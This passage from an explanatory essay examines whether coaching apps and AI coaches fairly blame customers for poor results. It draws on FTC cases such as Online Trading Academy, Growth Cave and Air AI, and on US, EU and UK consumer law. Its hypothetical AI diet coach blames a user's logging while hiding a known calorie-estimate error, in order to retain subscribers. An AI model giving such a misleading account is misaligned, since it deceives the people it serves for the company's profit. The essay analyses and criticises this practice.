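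The researchers find it hard to say who is responsible. Oreopoulos and Low write that the lack of dialogue is "less a defect of the AI tutor" than a lack of interest in learning among pupils. On the same page, they write that engagement responds to design, including defaults, structure and the interface. Khan says the paper attributes the problem to pupils' reluctance to seek help and an interface that offered help only when asked, rather than to any limit on what Khanmigo could do. But customers buy the interface along with the tutor. If pupils who are behind in maths rarely ask for help, a tutor that depends on their asking is a poor fit for them, even if its explanations are good.

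The comparison with medicine also supports the critics. When researchers test a drug, they normally count everyone they assigned to take it, including those who stopped, because a pill that most patients can't tolerate is less useful than one they can. If a manufacturer learned that 95% of patients were giving up on its drug, it would be expected to change the dose, and it could hardly advertise the results of the other 5% without mentioning those who gave up.

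Coaching apps can also make a goal easier when a user misses it, since the goal may have been too hard. Mohan, Venkatakrishnan and Hartzler (2020), in *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility*, built an app that sets walking goals for inactive people. When a user misses a goal, the app revises its estimate of what that person can manage and may suggest an easier target for the following week. The 21 people who tried it for six weeks reported exercising more, though the study had no comparison group.

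How fairly a company can blame a customer's poor results on low use depends on what it knew when it sold the product. If 95% of its customers have always used the app less than it advises, it can predict that the next customer will too. The company has a reasonable case for later telling customers they didn't do enough if it disclosed this before the sale and quoted the average result alongside the best one. Its case is much weaker if it advertised the top 5% and mentioned the other 95% only when they complained.

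An app that tells pupils they practised too little would also have to say how much more practice would help. The Tennessee trial suggests that an hour of practice on Khan Academy raises the scores of pupils who are behind by about 0.007 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise. If a pupil who practises for 10 minutes a week did the recommended 30, they would add 12 hours over a 36-week school year. At that rate, the extra practice would move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 past about three classmates. It would be true to tell this pupil "You practised too little", but most of what was holding them back would remain even after they did everything the app asked.

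## Consumer-protection cases over products that failed to deliver

Outsiders who test an app can show that an explanation it gave was wrong, but they can rarely show what the company knew at the time. Lawsuits can reveal this, because investigators can demand a company's surveys, emails and customer records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has sued several sellers of coaching and training whose customers mostly made no progress. In its complaints, the FTC describes what the sellers promised, what they knew about their customers' results and, occasionally, how they treated dissatisfied customers who complained.

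A complaint contains only one side's allegations. The FTC files one when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, and a court decides whether they are. Most of the cases below settled before a court ruled on the allegations. A settlement binds a company once a judge signs it, but it doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

### Online Trading Academy

Online Trading Academy taught people to trade shares, options, futures and currencies, and aimed its advertising at people in or near retirement. A free three-hour class led to a three-day workshop, usually costing $299, where staff on commission sold packages for up to $51,995. The FTC sued in February 2020, alleging that the company had taken in more than $370 million through deceptive claims.

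The company promised that anyone could succeed. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), the head of the workshop sales team compared the strategy to baking cookies, since you only had to follow the recipe. Another salesman told an undercover investigator that he had barely finished high school, and "if I can get it, anybody can get it". A presenter in New York said of his own success that "as long as I follow the system, the outcome will be provided".

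Like Heidi Powell's promise to dieters, this one implies that anyone who fails didn't follow the system. But here investigators could compare the promise with what the company knew.

In 2018 the academy asked its customers whether they were making money through trading and investing. Of those who replied, 3% said they were making a lot, 31% a little and 66% none. The results for people who had bought the most expensive membership weren't much better. The FTC alleges that the chief executive forbade anyone to take a copy of the survey out of the room, and that a second survey also found few people earning anything and many losing money. Data from a trading platform that the academy recommended showed that many customers had never traded, and that nearly 75% of those who had traded lost money.

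The effort explanation can be partly true, since nobody profits from a strategy they don't use, and some of the 66% may never have placed a trade. But they failed through lack of effort only if trading would have made them money. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 customers never trade and that 450 of the other 600 lose money. That leaves 850 people who gained nothing from the course. If the 400 had traded with the same results as the others, 300 of them would have lost money and 100 would not. Lack of effort would therefore explain at most 100 of the 850 failures, and not trading would have saved 300 people from a loss.

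The platform data don't show how closely the losing customers followed the strategy, so some may have lost by ignoring it. The FTC alleges that the academy didn't track its customers' trading, in which case it couldn't have known which ones. Telling a particular customer "you didn't apply the strategy properly" would have been a guess, and the academy would have had good reason, from its own figures, to suspect the strategy instead.

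Unlike the academy's sales pitch, the workshop's course book included a disclaimer in which customers acknowledged that their results would depend on their "individual skills, time availability and dedication". This is an effort explanation that also cites ability, and it was written before anyone had failed. The FTC alleged that many customers never became proficient, or lacked the time or money to use the strategy. It didn't deny that skill and time mattered, but objected that the academy had told customers they wouldn't need much skill, time or money. One infomercial said a few hours a month could be enough. An effort explanation can therefore be true and still count against a company that sold its product by saying it would take little effort.

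### How the academy treated customers who lost money

The complaint does not describe any instructor explaining a loss to a student. The FTC's investigators went undercover to free classes and workshops, where people were still deciding whether to buy, and recorded a lot of selling. Staff called "education counselors" used standard templates to draw up "customized" education plans, which helped them sell packages of courses. Some also looked at customers' lists of assets and suggested which retirement account to empty or borrow from to pay for the courses.

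In the comments below the FTC's article about the lawsuit, one reader wrote that invitations to come back for further training turned out to be pitches for more expensive classes. Another said that whenever they asked for help, student support tried to sell them another course. A third kept retaking a course in the hope of finally understanding it, much as the false-hope syndrome would predict. One person, who had studied trading for seven years and at best broken even, wrote that they felt they had failed their family.

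These comments suggest that when its training didn't work, the academy sold more training as the solution. They are weak evidence, because nobody checked them and, as one commenter pointed out, an article about a lawsuit attracts angry customers. They also describe the academy pushing sales more than blaming customers. The person who felt they had failed their family seems to have reached that conclusion alone, though years of hearing that anybody could do it may have contributed.

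Customers had three days to cancel. After that, the academy often refused refunds, and when it agreed to one, it often made the customer sign a contract not to criticise it. Some of these contracts barred negative comments to "any person or entity", including government agencies, and specifically banned them on blogs and social media. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 bans such restrictions on reviews in companies' standard contracts.

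Silencing customers also makes it easier to believe that those who fail didn't try hard enough. A student who loses money will probably suspect the course if they know that most other students lost money too, but is more likely to blame themselves if they have heard only from the retiree who made "$40,000 in a single trade."

The case ended in a settlement later in 2020. The court order included a judgment of $362 million, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants couldn't pay. The founder agreed to pay $8.3 million and hand over an aeroplane, a Bentley, a motor home and several other vehicles. Two colleagues agreed to pay about $900,000 between them. The academy also had to offer to cancel customers' remaining training debts. Each dollar of debt that customers chose to have cancelled reduced the founder's payment by 70 cents, up to a total reduction of $4 million.

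The order also requires the academy to have evidence for any claim about earnings, how quickly people can learn the strategy, or how much time and money they need to profit from it. The academy can no longer call its salespeople education counselors. According to the FTC, it also had to send a notice titled "Your Right to Post Honest Reviews and File Complaints" to customers who had signed the restrictive contracts.

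### Growth Cave and its undisclosed requirements

Growth Cave charged between $3,500 and $9,800 to help people create an online course on a subject they knew and sell it through YouTube advertisements. In its videos, the company talked about making $20,000 to $50,000 a month and told viewers that it was "literally IMPOSSIBLE to fail". It also said its AI software would automate nearly all the work. In one recorded sales call, a representative mentioned a $10,000 profit guarantee more than 30 times.

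The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Growth Cave's buyers ran into requirements nobody had mentioned. They had to complete a series of training modules and test several versions of their advertisements. Growth Cave wouldn't let them launch their course until the advertisements reached certain targets. Coaches took days to answer questions, and some buyers went through five or more coaches. People had to upload advertisements and enter messages into the AI software by hand. Most buyers never made a sale.

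One of the company's two chief executives claimed that everyone who had launched a course had made at least $10,000 in profit within 30 days. The FTC alleges that this was false, because several people had run their courses for a month or more without any profit. Even if true, the claim could have misled people because, like a compliant-user analysis, it counted only the customers who got through the programme, and the company decided who did. If 1,000 people buy and the company approves only the 20 whose advertisements do best, all 20 might succeed, but the claim would not cover the other 980.

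From about December 2022, Growth Cave advertised a more expensive service to customers who hadn't made progress. For another $30,000 to $50,000, its staff would do almost everything. The FTC alleges that this exploited the frustration of buyers who weren't getting the help they had already paid for. Hundreds of them bought it. The company had said there were only 25 places, but about 100 buyers came to an event in Texas, where many complained that they still weren't getting the promised support or making sales. Companies have an incentive to sell a more expensive product to customers who aren't making progress, but in this case the FTC alleges that the expensive product didn't work either.

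The FTC's complaint also covers CCA, a second Growth Cave programme that cost up to $6,800 and trained people to close sales by phone and text. Graduates were supposed to get paid work with one of the company's clients. When they complained that no work had arrived, the FTC alleges, Growth Cave often ignored them or denied doing anything wrong, "sometimes shifting blame onto the CCA purchaser".

The FTC gives no example of what the company said, so it's impossible to judge whether any particular customer deserved the blame. Some graduates may well have been poor at sales, but finding them a client was Growth Cave's job, and the FTC alleges that in some cases it didn't try. The few clients it did find were typically customers of its first programme who were struggling to sell anything themselves, so a graduate working for one of them could have done everything right and still earned nothing.

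Growth Cave also routinely deleted complaints from its internal message boards, according to the FTC. Customers who checked the boards to see whether others were having the same trouble would have seen fewer complaints than people had posted.

The defendants settled in 2025 and 2026. The FTC obtained judgments of about $48.6 million, which it partly suspended because the defendants couldn't pay in full. The two chief executives must sell assets including a multimillion-dollar house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. The orders ban the defendants from selling business opportunities or credit repair, and from making misleading claims about earnings, testimonials or AI. The orders don't cover what a seller may tell a customer who has failed.

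### Air AI

Air AI sold business coaching with software for $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to use and resell its "conversational AI" for $25,000 to $100,000. The AI was meant to hold long phone conversations and replace human sales staff. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company took about $19 million from customers, many of them small businesses.

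The FTC alleges that some customers had to finish each coaching module before they could open the next, and that some found the programme impossible to complete. They had expected daily one-to-one coaching from the founders but got group calls with little chance to ask a question. The AI often couldn't place calls, book appointments or record email addresses. To get it to work at all, customers had to write an answer to every question a caller might ask.

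One licence holder spent months building a test version for a construction company. The AI read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented answers to questions the script didn't cover. The licence holder eventually decided they couldn't show it to the company. Nobody could plausibly say this person hadn't tried. Without the months of testing, they might not have been sure the software was at fault, and a less diligent customer would have had less evidence against the same software.

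Air AI doesn't appear to have blamed its customers. When people asked for the refunds it had guaranteed, it delayed for months and then said it had no money. In an August 2024 email, one of the owners told several customers that the company was in "intense financial hardship" and that the owners had spent all their savings and given up their apartment. This was an explanation for the unpaid refunds, not for the product's failure. The FTC points out that Air AI kept selling licences after claiming to be out of cash.

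The March 2026 settlement bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. The judgment was for $18 million, but the FTC suspended nearly all of it. The operators will pay $50,000, about a quarter of a cent for every dollar customers allegedly paid.

### Sellers who insulted customers or kept no records

In 2011 the FTC sued Ivy Capital and a group of related companies, which charged $2,000 to $20,000 for coaching people who were starting internet businesses. Courthouse News reported the allegation that customers who kept asking for refunds "are often berated and insulted". The report doesn't quote the insults, which may have included accusations of laziness.

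The FTC also alleged that customers found it nearly impossible to build a profitable business even when they followed every step and worked much longer than the five to ten hours a week they had expected. This allegation matters more than the insults because, if it is true, those customers did not fail for lack of effort, and a coach who told them to work harder would have been wrong, however politely the coach said it.

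IYOVIA, formerly IM Mastery Academy, is closer to an ordinary app because it charged by the month. It sold training in currency and cryptocurrency trading for between $100 and several hundred dollars a month, and paid customers to recruit others. The FTC and Nevada sued it in May 2025, alleging that it had taken more than $1.2 billion. Bland (2025) reports in *FTC, Nevada AG Target Direct Seller IYOVIA in $1.2 Billion Lawsuit* that 60% of customers stopped paying for the training within a month and 90% within six months.

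The FTC used those figures as evidence that the training didn't deliver what the company claimed. A company could also use them to argue that most customers gave up too soon to learn anything, and the figures fit both explanations. The FTC alleges that the company kept no records of whether customers succeeded, so the company couldn't settle the question. An instructor whom it promoted as a "Master Trader" allegedly made no trading profits between 2018 and 2021, while the main index of large American companies returned more than 78%, which counts against the idea that customers simply needed more practice.

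IYOVIA denied the allegations, saying that it had hundreds of thousands of happy customers and that the FTC's own records contained very few complaints. Few complaints could mean that customers were satisfied, or that they blamed themselves and left quietly. Bland adds that companies of this kind typically stress that results vary with individual effort and market conditions, but this describes the industry and does not show what IYOVIA told customers who had lost money.

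The five lead defendants, including the company's co-owners, settled in May 2026, according to *IYOVIA/IM Mastery Academy/iMarketsLive*, a timeline by the consumer group Truth in Advertising. The FTC (2026) has since used the case to warn people about social media posts that promise wealth from "learning to trade".

### What customers had to do for a refund

These sellers' refund terms show how a condition can protect a company even when the product is at fault.

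| Seller | What customers expected | What the terms required |
|---|---|---|
| Online Trading Academy | Their money back if the training didn't work | Cancelling within three days, or often a promise not to criticise the company |
| Ivy Capital | A chance to try the coaching first | Cancelling within three days, before the company had usually delivered anything |
| Growth Cave | $10,000 in profit, guaranteed | Carrying on with the programme until they made it |
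| Air AI licence | Their money back for any reason | Waiting at least 120 days and, in some contracts, placing a set number of calls with the AI |

Growth Cave's salespeople called the guarantee a "safety net". When customers asked for refunds, the company replied that it had only promised to keep working with them until they made $10,000. That condition was in a contract that customers received after paying. Because it had no deadline, customers could never show that the programme had failed, however long they had been trying.

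Air AI's call requirement is the only real effort condition in the table. Requiring a minimum number of calls can reasonably ensure that customers try the software before judging it. But the FTC alleges that the software often couldn't place calls, so the fault that entitled customers to a refund could also have stopped them from qualifying for it. Air AI also charged customers by the minute for using the AI. If a contract required 5,000 calls, and each lasted two minutes at 10 cents a minute, a customer who already knew the product was faulty would have had to spend another $1,000 before asking for a refund.

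A weight-loss app might offer refunds only to customers who log every meal. If its photo log fails on home-cooked food, the company's records would show missed meals and the customer would lose the refund. Requiring effort for a refund is fair only if the product works well enough for the customer to meet the requirement.

### Brain training, dieting and cash advances

Regulators and customers have also taken action against mainstream apps, over other things.

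In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had advertised benefits without adequate scientific evidence. The company had suggested in its advertisements that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, would help people at work and at school and could protect them against memory loss and dementia. The case was about whether the games worked as advertised, not about what the company told players whose memory hadn't improved.

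Noom agreed in 2022 to settle a class action for $62 million, with $56 million in cash and $6 million in subscription credits. The customers who sued said that cheap trials had turned into expensive subscriptions without proper warning, and that Noom had made it hard to cancel, partly by making people do it through the app's virtual coach. The suit wasn't about customers failing to lose weight. But if the same coach also explains a customer's lack of progress, the company has an opportunity to slant that explanation when the customer is trying to leave, which is when it would be most profitable.

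Cleo AI makes a money app with a chatbot that comments on users' spending and can tease them about it if they ask. In 2025 it agreed to pay $17 million to settle an FTC case about its cash advances. The FTC alleged that Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 that almost nobody received, charged extra for "instant" money that could take until the next day to arrive, and stopped people from cancelling their subscriptions while they owed it money. The case did not concern the chatbot's remarks about why a user was short of cash.

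### What the charges covered

The FTC mostly challenged promises that sellers made before the purchase, while the Noom case was about billing and cancellation. None of these eight cases depended on how a company explained a customer's failure to them afterward. The Growth Cave complaint includes a passage about shifting blame, but only as background to charges about earnings claims, promises of help, testimonials, missing disclosures and credit repair.

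Some of the charges covered what sellers did after customers failed. The FTC charged Online Trading Academy with using contracts that restricted criticism, and Air AI with not paying refunds it owed. Investigators could prove either practice from documents, without having to find out why any particular customer had failed.

A company's explanation for a customer's failure is harder to disprove than its promise of success. An infomercial makes the same promise to every viewer, so investigators can compare it with the average customer's results. But "You didn't follow the system" is a claim about one person, and to disprove it the FTC would have to establish what that person did and what would have happened if they had done more. The agency has little reason to do this when a false earnings claim is enough to prove deception.

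The orders may still restrict some explanations indirectly. Online Trading Academy's order requires it to have evidence for claims about how much time people must spend to earn a significant income. An instructor who told a losing customer that another hour a day would make them profitable would seem to be making such a claim, but none of the cases here tested whether an order like this covers advice to existing customers.

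### Why these cases are weak evidence about ordinary apps

The FTC picks cases in which it believes a company has broken the law and harmed many people, so its complaints can't show how companies usually behave. They are also poor evidence of how companies explain a customer's lack of progress, because these sellers had less need to explain it. Online Trading Academy could collect up to $51,995 from a customer before that customer had made a single trade. A seller that has already been paid that much can ignore the customer, refuse a refund or say that it has gone broke. An app that charges $15 a month would need 289 years to collect as much from one customer, so it has to give its customers a reason to stay every month.

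The lack of blame in most of these complaints therefore doesn't suggest that ordinary apps avoid it. Those apps may well explain failure more often and more carefully than these sellers did.

But their explanations are also more likely to be true. Suppose an app's diet plan works for 60% of the people who follow it. If 100 customers don't follow the plan and don't lose weight, lack of effort is the real cause for about 60 of them. Among 100 academy customers who never traded, the figure would be about 25, if they would have done as well as the customers who did trade. For a product that works for nobody, it would be zero. All three companies could send the same message, "you did too little", and a customer would have no way to tell which kind of company had sent it.

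## Whether the law reaches a misleading explanation of failure

A company that tells a customer "you did too little" when its own data suggest the product is faulty may be breaking consumer-protection law, though none of the eight cases above depended on such a message. In the United States, the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and conduct that meets either one breaks the law.

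### Deception

Under a policy statement by the FTC (1983), what a company says, omits or does is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they do about the product.

In the earlier weight-loss example, the user cooks at home and logged every meal on 50 of 56 days. The company's tests had already found the 400-calorie error in its estimates. The coach writes, "You logged too few of your meals."

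That message is likely to mislead because it gives the wrong cause, and rewording it might not protect the company. "People who log every day tend to lose more" may be true, but the FTC treats an accurate statement as deceptive if it creates a false belief that a missing fact would have corrected. The company could instead phrase the message as an opinion, such as "I think you logged too little," but the FTC can also act against opinions that misrepresent their basis.

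A user who believes the message is probably acting reasonably. The FTC considers how a message affects the people it is aimed at, who in this case haven't lost weight and can't see the company's accuracy tests. If reasonable people could take a message in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This would apply even if the company argued that it only meant to remind users to log. A notice elsewhere in the app that the coach can make mistakes may not correct the false impression.

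The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about health or how well a product works. The company may even have measured the message's effect on users' decisions. In the hypothetical message test described earlier, the misleading message changed the decision of about one in ten thorough loggers.

The deception case therefore looks strong on these facts. It would be weaker for someone who logged on 30 of 56 days, because the logging explanation would be partly right and the FTC would have to show that leaving out the calorie error was misleading. The FTC also says it thinks carefully before suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, since their sellers depend on repeat purchases. A $15 subscription is cheap and renews every month, but users can't easily evaluate a calorie counter.

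### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act even if it deceives nobody. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Fifteen dollars is a small loss, but the FTC can count a small loss to many people as substantial. In the message test, the false explanation brought in an extra $6,000 a month. Users could have avoided the loss only by weighing their ingredients. The company could reply that the message helps people who do log too little, but it could provide that benefit by sending the message only to them.

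The unfairness test also helps when a company doesn't disclose how accurate its product is. An omission that isn't deceptive could still be unfair, and the FTC gives home insulation as an example. Buyers couldn't compare products because sellers had no standard way to measure them, so the FTC prescribed a test and made sellers disclose the result. Buyers of photo calorie counters have a similar problem.

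### Where a case could fail

A company's best defence may be that the coach's reply is personal advice rather than a commercial claim. The FTC (2016) limited another of its policy statements to commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection. To identify commercial speech, courts consider whether the words are an advertisement, whether they refer to a product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A reply on the cancellation screen that recommends the premium plan would probably count as commercial speech. A morning message about yesterday's lunch is harder to classify, although the FTC could argue that the company charged for a diagnosis and did not give an honest one.

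In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would make its case easier. As Keith Fentonmiller describes it in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), AI developers would probably be deceiving customers whenever they steered a model towards objectives that users don't expect. Keeping people subscribed could well be such an objective. But Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC's warning was aimed at companies that alter a model's answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

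Fentonmiller objects that the FTC didn't identify any deceived consumers, and that the Supreme Court gives interactive software such as video games full First Amendment protection. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government shouldn't decide what is true. These objections are weaker against a coach whose message contradicts its own company's accuracy tests, because a court could compare the two.

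The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but what the company knew affects whether customers get their money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from obtaining refunds under the provision it had used for decades. To get refunds from a company that hasn't broken a specific rule, the FTC must now win an order against it and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An internal report on the 400-calorie error would be good evidence of that. A company that never tested its estimates would be less likely to owe refunds, but it could still be found to have deceived customers, since the FTC also treats advertising claims as deceptive when the advertiser has no reasonable basis for them.

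Harm is easier to show for a group than for one person. The FTC regards injury as likely whenever people would have chosen differently without the deception, and the message test shows that some would have. But a customer who sues for damages, usually under state law, may have to show that the message caused their own loss. That is hard to show because, of every 50 users who logged thoroughly and renewed after being blamed, about 40 would have renewed anyway, and nobody can tell which 10 would have left.

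Companies are unlikely to escape liability by saying that no employee wrote the message. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, likewise tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it.

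### Typical results and "if you follow the plan"

Customers who believe that most people succeed are more likely to accept that they themselves did too little, and much of that belief comes from advertising. Weight-loss fraud was the most common type of fraud in the FTC's 2017 survey, affecting about 6.5 million consumers, according to FDLI's *The Hundred Years War* (2026).

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* cover advertisements in which a customer makes a claim such as "I lost 60 pounds". The FTC assumes that readers will take this as what customers generally achieve. If the advertiser can't show that it is, the advertisement should clearly state the results people can generally expect. Nutritional Outlook's *Weight-Loss Claims* points out that the Guides aren't law but indicate how the FTC is likely to interpret the law.

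The rule used to let advertisers disclose instead that a customer's experience had limited applicability, which often meant printing "results not typical" (Federal Register, 2008). The FTC removed that option in 2009, after its own research found that neither those words nor a blunter warning stopped enough readers from taking the testimonials as typical.

The qualifier "if you follow the plan" has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of a maths app, the few pupils who used it as advised gained 12 points, while the average gain across all pupils was 2.6. A company could accurately advertise a 12-point gain for pupils who follow the programme without disclosing how few pupils do.

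The Guides let an advertiser describe unusual circumstances instead of stating the average result. In one example, a woman lost 110 pounds in six months by drinking diet shakes, eating only raw vegetables and exercising for six hours a day. Readers can see that this is extreme, so the advertiser doesn't have to state the average weight loss. The advertiser would have to state it if the advertisement said only that she drank the shakes "together with diet and exercise". "Follow the plan" is closer to that vaguer wording, because it sounds like something an ordinary customer would do.

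An analysis of compliant users doesn't show that the app caused their weight loss, even if it uses a precise condition such as logging every meal for six months. A company that implies its app caused the loss also needs evidence for that claim.

Advertisers can also avoid the rule. New Hope's *How Weight Loss Ads Slip Past the FTC* describes ads that use photographs without numbers, or show so many different results that none looks typical. The American Bar Association's *Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook* (2017) adds that typical results are hard to measure, and subscriptions make them harder to measure because people who quit stop reporting their weight.

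### European and British rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may suit this case better than American law. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions that are likely to cause an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as keeping a product or cancelling a contract. The directive lists "the results to be expected from" a product's use among the subjects on which a company may not mislead consumers.

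A personalised message can be a misleading practice even if only one user receives it. In a 2015 case before the EU's Court of Justice, the cable company UPC had given the wrong end date for a paid period to a Hungarian customer, who ended up paying for two services at once. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected one person and UPC hadn't intended it. The directive also lets national courts require a company to prove its factual claims, which would help with claims that can be checked only against the company's logs and accuracy tests.

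By contrast, the EU's AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A few wasted $15 payments would probably not count as significant harm. A coach that kept telling someone with an eating disorder to try harder might come closer, as might a trading coach that encouraged a customer to risk their savings again. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

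The European Commission published its proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive but keep most of its substance. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that the draft makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision. A misleading message that kept a subscriber logging for another month could therefore break the law even if they weren't about to renew. The draft also recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, which might cover someone who has just failed at a fifth diet.

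According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the draft act would ban any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. But Parliament and the Council of member states hadn't taken positions when the draft appeared, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force.

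Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. Shortly before its publication, Peters (2026) presented the technology industry's objection in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Scholars at the DSA Observatory (2026) had earlier asked for a duty on companies not to exploit "digital asymmetry". Telling users that they failed for lack of effort, when they can't check this against the company's accuracy data, seems a good example of such exploitation.

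Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU and has strengthened their enforcement. Since April 2025, Part 4 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited misleading actions and omissions before, during and after a contract (Business Companion). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In a statement on the launch of Meta's Muse assistant, the CMA (2026) said that what people are told while using a product must not mislead them or omit key information, and that suppliers of AI agents will always know far more than customers about the agents' limitations.

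The regulator has mostly dealt with more familiar problems. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports 20 investigations since the new regime began and more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. Most of the cases it describes are about prices or reviews.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main difficulty in the weight-loss case |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | In force | Personal advice may have free-speech protection, and refunds are hard to obtain |
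| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | In force | National authorities have to find out about private messages |
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation (EU) | In force since February 2025 | The harm must be significant |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Proposed in November 2026 | It isn't law |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK) | These rules in force since April 2025 | No known case about an explanation of failure |

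### Duties in finance

Some financial companies have to do more than avoid misleading people. An American investment adviser, including a robo-adviser, has a fiduciary duty, which means it must serve the client's interest and not put its own first. Brokers have a narrower duty to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If a robo-adviser's fee caused part of a client's loss and it blamed the whole loss on volatile markets, it would have trouble reconciling that explanation with its fiduciary duty.

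Many money apps only track spending or lend small sums, so they aren't investment advisers. A different American law bars them from "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on the company to act in their interests. A chatbot that calls itself a money coach encourages that kind of reliance.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires companies to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial goals. They must also monitor whether customers get good outcomes. A company that found its budgeting app didn't help people in debt would find it hard to justify still telling them to check the app more often.

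In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to guide investors. These firms would have had to check whether the technology put their interests ahead of the investor's and, if it did, eliminate or neutralise the effect. Disclosing the conflict wouldn't have been enough. Critics said the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

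### What might work better

The SEC had some reason to look beyond disclosure. Disclosing a conflict of interest did little to protect people in the experiments by Barron and Fries and by Greubel and colleagues. It would be easy to add "We earn more if you stay" to a coach's message, but users still wouldn't know whether their logs or the calorie estimates were at fault. So and Imas's results suggest that a warning about the conflict may do more good in the system prompt.

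Stating the measurement error beside the diagnosis would be more useful. A coach could write, "You logged 50 of 56 days. Our estimates for home-cooked food can be 400 calories a day too low, which would cancel your planned deficit." The user could then see that the six missed days probably aren't the main problem. Regulators could borrow from the insulation rule and require the maker of every calorie counter to test it on photos of the same weighed meals and publish its average error. None of the studies discussed here tested whether users would understand such a figure or act on it.

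If companies add warnings to every message, people will stop reading the warnings. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) fears that one of the Digital Fairness Act's rules could become the next cookie banner. The coach could limit this by mentioning an error only when it is large enough to change the explanation. An error of 20 calories a day wouldn't matter to someone with a planned deficit of 400.

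Companies could also publish results for everyone who signed up, which would show how many people succeed before anyone blames the users who fail. This is difficult when customers stop reporting their results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers still weigh themselves after six months and have lost an average of 5 kilograms. If the other 700 lost nothing, the average loss across all 1,000 is 1.5 kilograms, and if they gained 1 kilogram each, it is 0.8. A company could publish that range along with the number of customers who stopped reporting. But a company might look worse than a competitor only because its customers have harder problems, which would give it a reason to turn such people away.

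Records of message tests would show investigators which explanations a company tried, how many people renewed after each, and whether the company checked that the explanations were true. Most companies that run these tests already store the renewal figures, so the main extra work would be recording whether each message matched the recipient's data. The CMA's guidance recommends testing AI agents before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, but it isn't legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Requiring these records could discourage companies from looking for problems, unless regulators treated a failure to check as seriously as a bad result.

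An outside audit doesn't depend on a company's willingness to examine its own product. The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues showed that audits can distinguish one product from another, though it didn't test whether publishing the results changed anyone's behaviour. A month of 400 accounts in a $15-a-month app would cost $6,000, not including the work of reading the replies. A regulator could afford that, but it is a lot for a small developer, so it would make sense to start with the largest apps.

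The most serious objection is that honest messages might make people give up. Hamm and colleagues' retraining helped some students while making them put less weight on causes they couldn't control. A warning about calorie estimates could make users put more weight on such causes, and someone who was about to start logging properly might decide there was no point. But a coach can admit a fault and still give the user something to do, as in "Our estimates run low on home-cooked food, so weigh your dinners this week and we will correct your target." It is unclear whether that motivates people as well as blaming them does, but companies with thousands of stalled users could test it within a few months.
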